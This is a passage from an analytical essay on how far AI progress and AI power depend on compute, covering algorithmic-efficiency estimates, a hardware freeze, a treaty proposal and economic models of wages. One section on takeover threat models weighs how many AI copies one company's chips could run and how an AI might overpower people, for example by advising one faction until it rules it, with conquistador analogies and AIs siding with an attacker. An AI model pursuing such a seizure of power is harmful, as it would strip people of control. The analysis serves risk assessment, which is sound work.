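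There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so applying the result at that scale requires a very long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such effects in historical data and found them negligible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2, or about 2.5 times faster each year, even though the target stayed the same size.

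| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching a 2012 image classifier | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Under 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to large models | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
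| Ho and colleagues | Recent models at the frontier | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

A freeze on chips wouldn't by itself stop training runs from growing. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could in principle do the 10^26 operations of a frontier training run in under two hours. No company owns more than a fraction of them, but companies could pool their chips or train for longer. They could also run fewer experiments and use that compute for training. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. To block the gains that depend on scale, governments would have to limit the size of training runs as well as the number of chips.

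### Spending more compute on each problem

A model can also do better without more training if it runs for longer or makes several attempts. Mathematics is a good place to measure this because a computer can check the proofs.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

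Four of the five models that Epoch tested solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. At $300 per problem, a full run costs about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution.

An accounting error turned this run into a small test of a larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch had charged GPT-6 Astra at the prices of an older, cheaper model, so its failed attempts had actually used about $550 each. With the extra money, the model solved one more problem for $405, but Epoch left that solution out of the official score.

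Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. Spending had increased by a factor of 11 and the number of solutions by a factor of 2.5, so the average cost of a solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

The cheapest solution to each of the five problems cost between $47 and $617. Most of the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried, but solved two others only once in three attempts, so some of the benefit of extra spending comes from trying again.

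These results don't show where the limit is, because they come from one model and a test that also requires it to translate its proof into Lean, which can be harder than finding the proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The list doesn't include the cost of those proofs, so the increase could come from a better model, more spending or both.

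On fixed hardware, using more compute on one problem leaves less for others. An owner who uses ten times as much compute on each problem can work on only a tenth as many. This is worthwhile for a few very valuable problems, but it can't make an AI better at everything at once.

### Anthropic's training-code test

AI can also speed up work on fixed hardware by writing faster software. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

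Anthropic warns that this result isn't a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. Real training code has much less room for improvement. Well-run clusters already reach 35 to 50 per cent of their chips' rated speed, so even perfect code could only double or triple the speed of a run that does the same operations. The comparison between models is more informative. Within a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person on this task to doing far better.

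The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, whereas researchers have to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic tested how well Claude models, including Mythos Preview, make that decision, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

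In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

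Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a research project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up. If running code takes nine-tenths of a project's time and becomes 52 times faster, the whole project becomes 8.5 times faster. Even if the code ran instantly, the project would be only 10 times faster. Anthropic has already hit this limit, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

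### Whether more researchers can make up for fixed hardware

AI research needs labour, to think of ideas and write code, and compute, to test the ideas in experiments. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a company could run a huge number of them. Forethought's model starts with an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. If the company has no more chips for experiments than before, how much faster will its research go?

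Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. For researchers and chips, it is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of researchers to chips when chips become 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because extra frames are useless without wheels. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high elasticity.

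A standard formula for research output is:

**R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

- R is research output, compared with today's.
- L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI.
- E is the compute available for experiments.

Labour and compute matter equally at the start because the formula gives each a weight of ½. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(L × E). The table keeps E at today's level.

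| σ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |
| 2 | 240 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below one, fixed hardware limits the speed of research no matter how many researchers there are. Amdahl's law is the case where σ is one half. The limit can still be high. With σ at 0.8, research could go up to 16 times faster. If σ is one or more, there is no limit, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

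Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), based on how the companies' mix of labour and compute changed as relative prices changed. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, with σ above one. In a second version, which accounted for full-scale tests of ideas needing more compute as the best models get bigger, σ was about zero, meaning extra researchers would add almost nothing.

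The two results have opposite implications, and the data are too limited to show which version is right. AI companies publish little about their research compute or wages, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece together estimates of both. They later worked with Cunningham on his paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes that limited compute would stop rapid progress. Economists estimate σ from fairly small changes in ordinary industries, so their figures may not apply when labour becomes hundreds of times more abundant. Better researchers can also learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. He adds that training runs have grown so quickly that companies can run fewer experiments near full scale than they once could, yet algorithmic progress hasn't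 slowed.

Davidson's last argument would be his strongest if the measured progress came from new ideas. But if Gundlach and his co-authors are right, some of it came from larger training runs, and would have continued even if fewer experiments had produced fewer new ideas. Davidson's point about small experiments also has a weakness, since small tests can miss the designs that matter most at large scale. His case that labour can partly replace compute is still convincing, but it is much less clear that labour could do so without limit.

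AIs that do research also run on chips. Under a hardware freeze, a company that wants more of them has to take compute away from its experiments or its customers. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets each chip do more research from progress that lets AI take over tasks that previously only people could do. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is below one, so more AI labour on some tasks can't fully replace missing human work on others. Its model doesn't include shortages of compute for experiments, which could slow research even after AI had taken over every task.

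### Whether progress would feed on itself

Cunningham and his co-authors ask how much a better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, so they don't have to choose a value for σ. If the effect is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method on a different scale. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/0.065, or about 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that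 the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

This suggests that AI is speeding up research, but not enough for the process to accelerate on its own. The 9 per cent figure rests on reported productivity gains, which are often too high. But the authors think the effect has been getting stronger, and it would need to grow by only about two-thirds to reach the threshold.

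Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. AI might quickly improve the parts of its software that are easy to test, such as the code that runs on each chip. Once these were close to perfect, the rate of progress would depend on how quickly AI could improve the remaining parts.

### A five-year freeze on hardware

Suppose governments had frozen the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, when there were about 20 million H100-equivalents. The next table shows the situation five years later if software became 1.5, 3 or 6 times as efficient each year. The fourth column gives the time needed to reach the same effective compute if the stock of chips had instead grown 2.5-fold each year.

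| Software gain per year | Gain over five years | Effective stock of H100-equivalents | Time to get there without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 150 million | 1.5 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.9 billion | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 160 billion | 3.3 years |

In the middle case, the frozen chips could do as much in 2030 as 4.9 billion H100s running 2025 software. The freeze would have delayed progress by a little over two years. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, people would still have 99.5 per cent of physical compute, so that share would be a poor measure of what the machines could do. Even the largest gain in the table is well below Forethought's estimate of how far software could eventually improve.

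These are estimates of training efficiency, and the compute needed to run a model may not fall at the same rate. The gains in the table also depend on software improving at a steady pace, although past gains came while research effort was growing quickly. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year. If effort stopped growing and produced the same absolute improvement each year, the five-year gain would be about 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. That is close to the 7.6-fold gain in the first row of the table.

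Research effort could still grow somewhat under a freeze on chips, because companies could hire more people and their AI would become more helpful. If each extra point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by 9 per cent, the five-year gain becomes about 17-fold. At 15 per cent, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, it returns to the full 243-fold. So if AI doesn't become much better at research, the progress shown in the lower half of the table is too fast, and a freeze would delay progress by more than three years out of five.

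### The MIRI treaty proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes much stricter limits. It comes from the MIRI team that produced the catch-up estimate. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would control AI chips, restrict the scale of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the two countries don't trust each other, each would need ways to check that the other was complying. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

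Limits on training runs would become much less effective if software kept improving. Suppose the limit were 10^24 operations, a hundredth of a recent frontier run. If training efficiency grew threefold a year, a developer could match today's frontier models within that limit after about four years. At sixfold it would take two and a half years, and at 1.5-fold more than 11. At MIRI's catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year, it would take between 13 and 20 months. Those rates depend partly on distillation from stronger models. Strong models already exist, so the agreement would also have to control who could use them to train others.

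Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would have to know how fast secret research was moving. Scher and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by restricting the research itself. If even an imperfectly enforced ban cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, software would improve about 14-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Large data centres need a lot of power and equipment, while a few people with a modest number of chips can test many ideas. Researchers could also use permitted AI systems to write code or prepare training data, which would look much like ordinary business use. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. The ban would also block some useful work, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a medical model may do the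 same for a dangerous one.

If the biggest advances need large experiments, the chip limits would help enforce the research ban, because secret laboratories would struggle to test new designs or even recognise the good ones. If small experiments are enough, as Davidson suggests, the agreement would depend far more on inspecting research and on researchers' cooperation. The scale experiments by Gundlach et al. are therefore directly relevant to how well such a treaty could work, and larger versions would be worth running before anyone drafts the limits.

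The treaty would have to restrict chip production as well as training. If factories kept making chips while training runs were limited, unused computing capacity would build up. A country that left the agreement could then train a far larger model almost immediately.

Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Anthropic, which supports having the option of a pause, says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

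## Whether an AI needs most of the world's compute to overpower people

Stiefel and Coggan's energy estimate is enormous largely because they set G, the number of people the machine has to outdo, at eight billion. If G is one and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, their superintelligence needs about as much power as an electric kettle. Whether energy limits protect people from such a machine therefore depends on whether it would have to outthink everyone alive to overpower them.

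### Why an AI might have to outthink everyone

Stiefel and Coggan chose the whole population because each brain does a different job, and together these jobs keep the species going. They point out that even building a footpath takes spatial planning and skill with several tools.

Katja Grace makes a stronger version of this argument, without any claim about energy, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he lives among people who have saved up discoveries for thousands of years, and he can deal with them through banks, phones and the internet. Without those discoveries, Grace writes, human intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

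If she is right, an AI that is twice as clever as a person won't have technology twice as good as humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. To build a better weapon alone, an AI would have to match the work of the whole project. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power either. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies and legal rights matter too, and people could refuse to give them to an AI.

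This is a good argument against a takeover by one slightly superhuman AI, but it doesn't support setting G at eight billion. A hundred thousand people were fewer than one in 20,000 of those alive in the 1940s. They relied on everyone else for food, steel and electricity, and on centuries of physics, which an AI could read. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at working together. She is less sure about knowledge that nobody has written down, such as some of what went into designing a factory.

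### Why a small share might be enough

Most human thought serves no common aim, since people spend much of their time asleep, looking after children or competing with each other. *How many people in the world do research and development* cites a UNESCO count of 7.8 million full-time researchers in 2013, but describes it as an undercount because it covers only the G20 countries. If each of them works 2,000 hours a year, research takes up about 0.02 per cent of the running time of eight billion brains. Even with three times as many researchers, the figure would be below 0.1 per cent.

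Copies of one AI model could put far more of their time into a single project than people could. They start with the same knowledge and could share the same goals, though identical training doesn't guarantee that they would cooperate. A copy that thinks at human speed and never stops works more than four times as many hours a year as a full-time employee. It can also think faster, but running it ten times faster takes roughly ten times the compute, so speed doesn't increase the total amount of thinking that given hardware can do. Thinking faster can still let the AI finish a plan before its opponents react.

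In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that combines these advantages. Its AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks how a national security adviser should react if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, although their number would equal only 0.6 per cent of the human population. They would have no bodies, but he says they could control existing robots and build more.

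What he describes would require either a great deal of hardware or an AI that uses less compute than a brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a million copies thinking ten times faster than people would take 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total sold through 2025. At a hundred times human speed, they would take 50 million. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of its compute. Even if that company had all 100 million H100-equivalents in the forecast, 6 per cent of them would give each copy only a quarter of the compute needed to run a brain at that speed.

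Holden Karnofsky thinks AI of human ability could be enough to overpower people. He estimates on Cold Takes that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky agrees that total numbers and resources matter, but thinks AI could catch up quickly. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to his essay, agrees that a takeover is plausible, but not that it depends on so many copies.

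### One company's hardware

An AI that tried to seize power might at first have only the chips of the company that built it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, based on their power capacity, spending and data centre size. The table gives each developer's share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time.

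| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of running AI compute | Brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3 to 2.2) | 11% | 3.4 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5) | 10% | 3.2 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7) | 7% | 2.4 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6) | 6% | 2.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million (0.55 to 0.7) | 4% | 1.2 million |

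If only 12 million chips were running because new ones take longer to install, OpenAI's share was closer to 15 per cent. The five developers together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media, image generators and much else.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. The company that trains a model is therefore often not the one that can shut down the data centre it runs in.

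Compute may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two largest users started with 20 per cent of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

OpenAI's 3.4 million brain-equivalents are about one for every 2,400 people. Running day and night, they would match the working hours of 15 million full-time researchers, about twice the UNESCO count. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

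| FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents | Full-time researchers with the same hours | Compared with 7.8 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 340 million | 1.5 billion | 190 times as many |
| 10^15 | 3.4 million | 15 million | Twice as many |
| 10^17 | 34,000 | 150,000 | 2 per cent as many |

These figures assume every chip runs at full speed and does nothing else. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, and the rest went to research and training. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) assumes they reach 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed when running models, and its central estimate implies about 12 per cent. If only half the chips were available and ran at that speed, the middle row would fall from 15 million researchers to about 900,000. An AI that had taken control of the company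 could stop serving customers, but its chips would still have to wait for data.

Epoch AI also tried counting the work that models produce, which avoids guessing how much a brain computes. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining both methods, Epoch estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. If a brain is assumed to compute 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch calls this gap 500-fold, but its own figures make it about 70-fold.

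Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an hour of expert work takes about 30 minutes on one H100. Epoch AI's central figure is about 12 minutes. The estimates are fairly close, but both cover only tasks that the models could already do. A company can't get a human researcher's abilities just by buying chips that match a brain's FLOP/s. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including the two most capable by its index, and none met its standard for an employee.

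Memory also limits how many copies of an AI can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on frontier models. That is at most about 2 per cent of the human population, though the same memory could run billions of agents based on small, efficient models. For the next year or so, an AI that needs as much memory as today's best models would have to overpower people with far fewer copies than there are people.

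### Small forces that conquered large populations

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts that small groups have overpowered much larger populations before, citing three Spanish and Portuguese expeditions in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, but he came back with local allies and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also seized its emperor, although the Spanish took another 40 years to gain full control. Afonso de Albuquerque had captured major ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually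 with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons fully explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the invaders also had more experience of this kind of war, from which they had learned whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise. An AI might get a similar advantage from being somewhat better at strategy and persuasion, without needing miraculous technology.

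Many historians give more of the credit to the Spaniards' local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés made the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. He had started with a tiny force, but he won with an army that may have been as large as his enemy's. Kokotajlo accepts that the alliances were crucial and suggests that an AI could win the same way, by advising one group of people in a war against another and gradually becoming the real ruler of the group it advises.

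Disease is the other common objection. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Readers of the essay cited two popular histories that give disease a major role, *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *1493*. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that the defenders still fought hard. He added that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall view.

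Kokotajlo's reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during a devastating plague and a civil war. An epidemic can also weaken a state far out of proportion to the number of deaths, because it kills commanders and leaves disputes over who should succeed them. Afonso's case avoids this problem, but he took ports rather than whole empires, and his ships were better than his enemies'. Kokotajlo concedes that if disease was important, the cases show only that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a much larger one during a time of chaos.

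Three successful expeditions are enough to show that a small force can defeat a much larger population, though not how often such attempts work. If the Aztec empire had five million people, Cortés started with one man for every 10,000 of them. OpenAI's 3.4 million brain-equivalents are a larger proportion of humanity than that. The comparison isn't exact, because his men could fight from the day they landed, while an AI would first need people or machines to act for it.

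### What totals can say about a conflict

Comparing total compute is most useful for judging whether AIs could win through numbers alone. If AIs were no cleverer or better organised than people, they would need to be about as numerous, which isn't yet possible at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Stiefel and Coggan's figure for eight billion brains applies to this case, but an AI that was better at planning or found enough human allies might need much less power to defeat humanity.

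Having most of the world's compute wouldn't guarantee that an AI could overpower people. Data centres depend on people for electricity and repairs, and their owners can switch them off. An AI could also have most of the compute without controlling weapons, factories or food.

Grace points out that an AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. If an AI took over all of OpenAI's hardware, other companies and governments would still have between 85 and 90 per cent of the world's running AI compute, and could use it to defend themselves. Karnofsky finds little comfort in this, because the AIs they relied on might share the attacker's goals and join it. Whether other AIs would help people or turn against them could therefore matter more than how much compute the attacker had at the start.

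## Economic models of people and AI competing for compute and energy

An AI's owners can buy the energy that people need without having to overpower anyone. Economists have therefore asked what people would earn if AI could do every job, and whether they could still afford food and electricity. The answer depends mostly on which resource is scarcest. People can keep earning a good living if it is chips, but wages could fall below the cost of staying alive if it is energy or land.

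### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two producers can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The gain depends on what each gives up by doing a job, which economists call the job's opportunity cost. A 2026 essay on Econlib gives the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. He could wind bobbins faster than his apprentice, but every hour he spent winding was an hour away from the loom, so the apprentice did it. The apprentice had a comparative advantage in winding because his opportunity cost was lower.

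Noah Smith applies this to AI on Noahpinion, with an example in which an AI and a person can each work as an engineer or a doctor. The table shows the value each produces in an hour. All the numbers are his except the $50, which stands in for a value he doesn't specify.

| | As an engineer | As a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of AI compute | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| One person | $50 | $200 |

The AI is five times better than the person at medicine and 40 times better at engineering. If the AI sees patients and the person does engineering, together they produce $1,050 an hour. If they swap jobs, they produce $2,200, the most they can. A clinic that wanted the AI would have to pay at least the $2,000 an hour it can earn in engineering, for an hour of medicine worth only $1,000. The clinic would do better to hire the person for anything up to $200 an hour.

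The person keeps her job only because compute is limited. If a second unit of compute had no more valuable use, the clinic would use it instead of her. Smith's argument therefore depends on a producer-specific constraint, the scarcity of chips.

Some readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer, richer people want more of what AI does best, and using AI for anything else becomes even more wasteful. He imagines a world where output per person is $10 million a year and people happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. Reaching that output from the present American level of about $85,000 would take 26 years if output per person grew by 20 per cent a year, or 50 years at 10 per cent. If an appointment costs $200 today, doctors' fees would rise only tenfold while output per person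 rose nearly 120-fold.

### Energy and the example of horses

Smith makes an exception for energy, because both people and AI need it. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Everyone would still have a comparative advantage in something, but they might not earn enough from it to live on.

This is roughly what happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them when motor vehicles arrived. Smith notes that food was getting cheaper, so it wasn't the main problem. Horses also took up city land and their keepers' time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Anton Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent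 Agents (AIAs)* (2019) uses the same example, quoting the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that people would become less important in production just as horses had after the invention of the tractor.

Unlike horses, people own property and vote, and Smith expects most governments to tax or limit AI before letting their citizens starve. But governments haven't always intervened. In late nineteenth-century India, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

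Smith also doubts that energy will become the main limit on AI, because turning energy into compute is so difficult. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so the rising cost must come from other things, most of which people don't consume. This is a good reason to think energy isn't the only constraint today, but it doesn't show that compute will stay scarce, because each new factory also makes better chips. Rock's Law implies that factory costs rise by about 19 per cent a year, while chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year.

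The Econlib essay argues that cheap compute is close to its physical limits. It calculates that transistors can shrink by only another factor of 140, which is less than the 280-fold drop in the cost of running an AI as good as GPT-3.5 between 2022 and 2024. But the factor of 140 refers to length, and shrinking transistors that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. Smaller models and better software, which don't depend on transistor size, have also helped lower the cost of running AI.

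### Newman's objections

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, the blogger Steve Newman asked why anyone would leave the supply of chips limited. He imagined a ruler of the planet who cares only about material wealth. In the short term, the ruler has a fixed number of chips and might as well employ people. In the long term, he can build more chip factories, and almost everything people use would help him do it. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, a field could hold solar panels, and building materials could go into robots instead of houses. To keep people alive, the ruler would have to give up all the AI he could have built with the same resources.

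In Smith's example, the AI's time is worth $2,000 an hour because there is only one unit of compute. Suppose companies can build and run more units for $500 an hour each. They will keep adding them until a unit earns only $500 an hour, whether it does engineering or medicine. The human doctor does a fifth as much work as a unit of compute, so she can then charge no more than $100 an hour. If the cost of a unit falls to $50 an hour, she can charge no more than $10.

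Smith replied that the outcome depends on how technology develops, which he said he didn't know. He agreed that the world could keep building chip factories even as each became more expensive. Newman doesn't expect any natural limit on AI production to be strong enough to protect wages.

Newman has the better argument about the long run, because manufacturers can eventually fix every known shortage in the chip supply chain. Until they do, Smith's argument matters, because companies have to choose which jobs to give their AI.

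In an earlier blog post, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024), Newman raises other objections, including that an AI might finish a job before its owner could explain it to a person, and that the jobs left for people could change faster than anyone can retrain. Smith shares the worry about retraining. He says that if AI took over medicine for ten years and then became too valuable to use for it, the medical schools would have withered away.

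Newman also points out that most jobs use valuable materials or equipment, and an AI may get more out of them. Suppose an operating theatre costs $1,000 an hour, and an operation takes an AI one hour and a human surgeon two. Even if the surgeon works for free, choosing her costs the hospital an extra $1,000 in theatre time, so it will hire her only if the AI's compute would cost more than that. This objection is serious because even if chips stay fairly scarce, a person who wastes enough of some other resource may not be worth employing at any wage.

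### Limiting the energy that goes to data centres

Newman and Smith largely agreed in the end. They thought people would be safe if AI production ran into a natural limit, if governments imposed an artificial one, or if everyone received a share of the wealth. If none of these happened, much of the population could become destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill.

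He proposed capping the energy that data centres can use, which he called the "one simple super-regulation" needed to protect people. Energy would then be a producer-specific constraint, because AI's owners couldn't exceed their allowance at any price. As an alternative, he suggested nationalising natural resources and sharing out the income, as Alaska does with part of its oil revenue. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI.

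Smith returned to the idea in August 2026, after New York and Texas had paused data centre construction. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he says that limits on AI's resources make sense in the long run, but a broad ban now would cut off the main source of American growth.

A cap on AI's energy use also doesn't limit how much energy its owners buy for other purposes. If most of the world's income went to a few thousand people, they could still outbid everyone else for the energy to run their houses, factories and aircraft. Sharing the income would prevent this.

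### Restrepo's model

Smith's example has only two jobs and fixed prices. Restrepo models a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. For each kind of work:

**X = L + Q / α**

- X is the amount of work done.
- L is the amount that people do.
- Q is the compute that machines use for it.
- α is the compute needed to replace one person at that work.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without any more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

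Restrepo finds that as compute grows, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. If they did only half of it and left the rest to people, machines would do more of their half every year, while the amount of work done by people stayed about the same. The work left to people would become increasingly scarce relative to the rest, so moving some compute to it would raise output. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. AI in Restrepo's model is like a large country trading with a small one, which can make both goods for itself and so determine their relative price.

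A worker's compute-equivalent is the most compute needed to replace her in any one job. In Smith's example, a person does a fifth as much medicine as a unit of compute and a fortieth as much engineering. Her compute-equivalent is therefore a fifth of a unit, and she should work as a doctor.

Once machines can do all bottleneck work, the economy's total output is:

**Y = A × (Q + H) + N**

- Y is total output.
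- A is what one extra unit of compute adds to output.
- Q is the compute of all machines.
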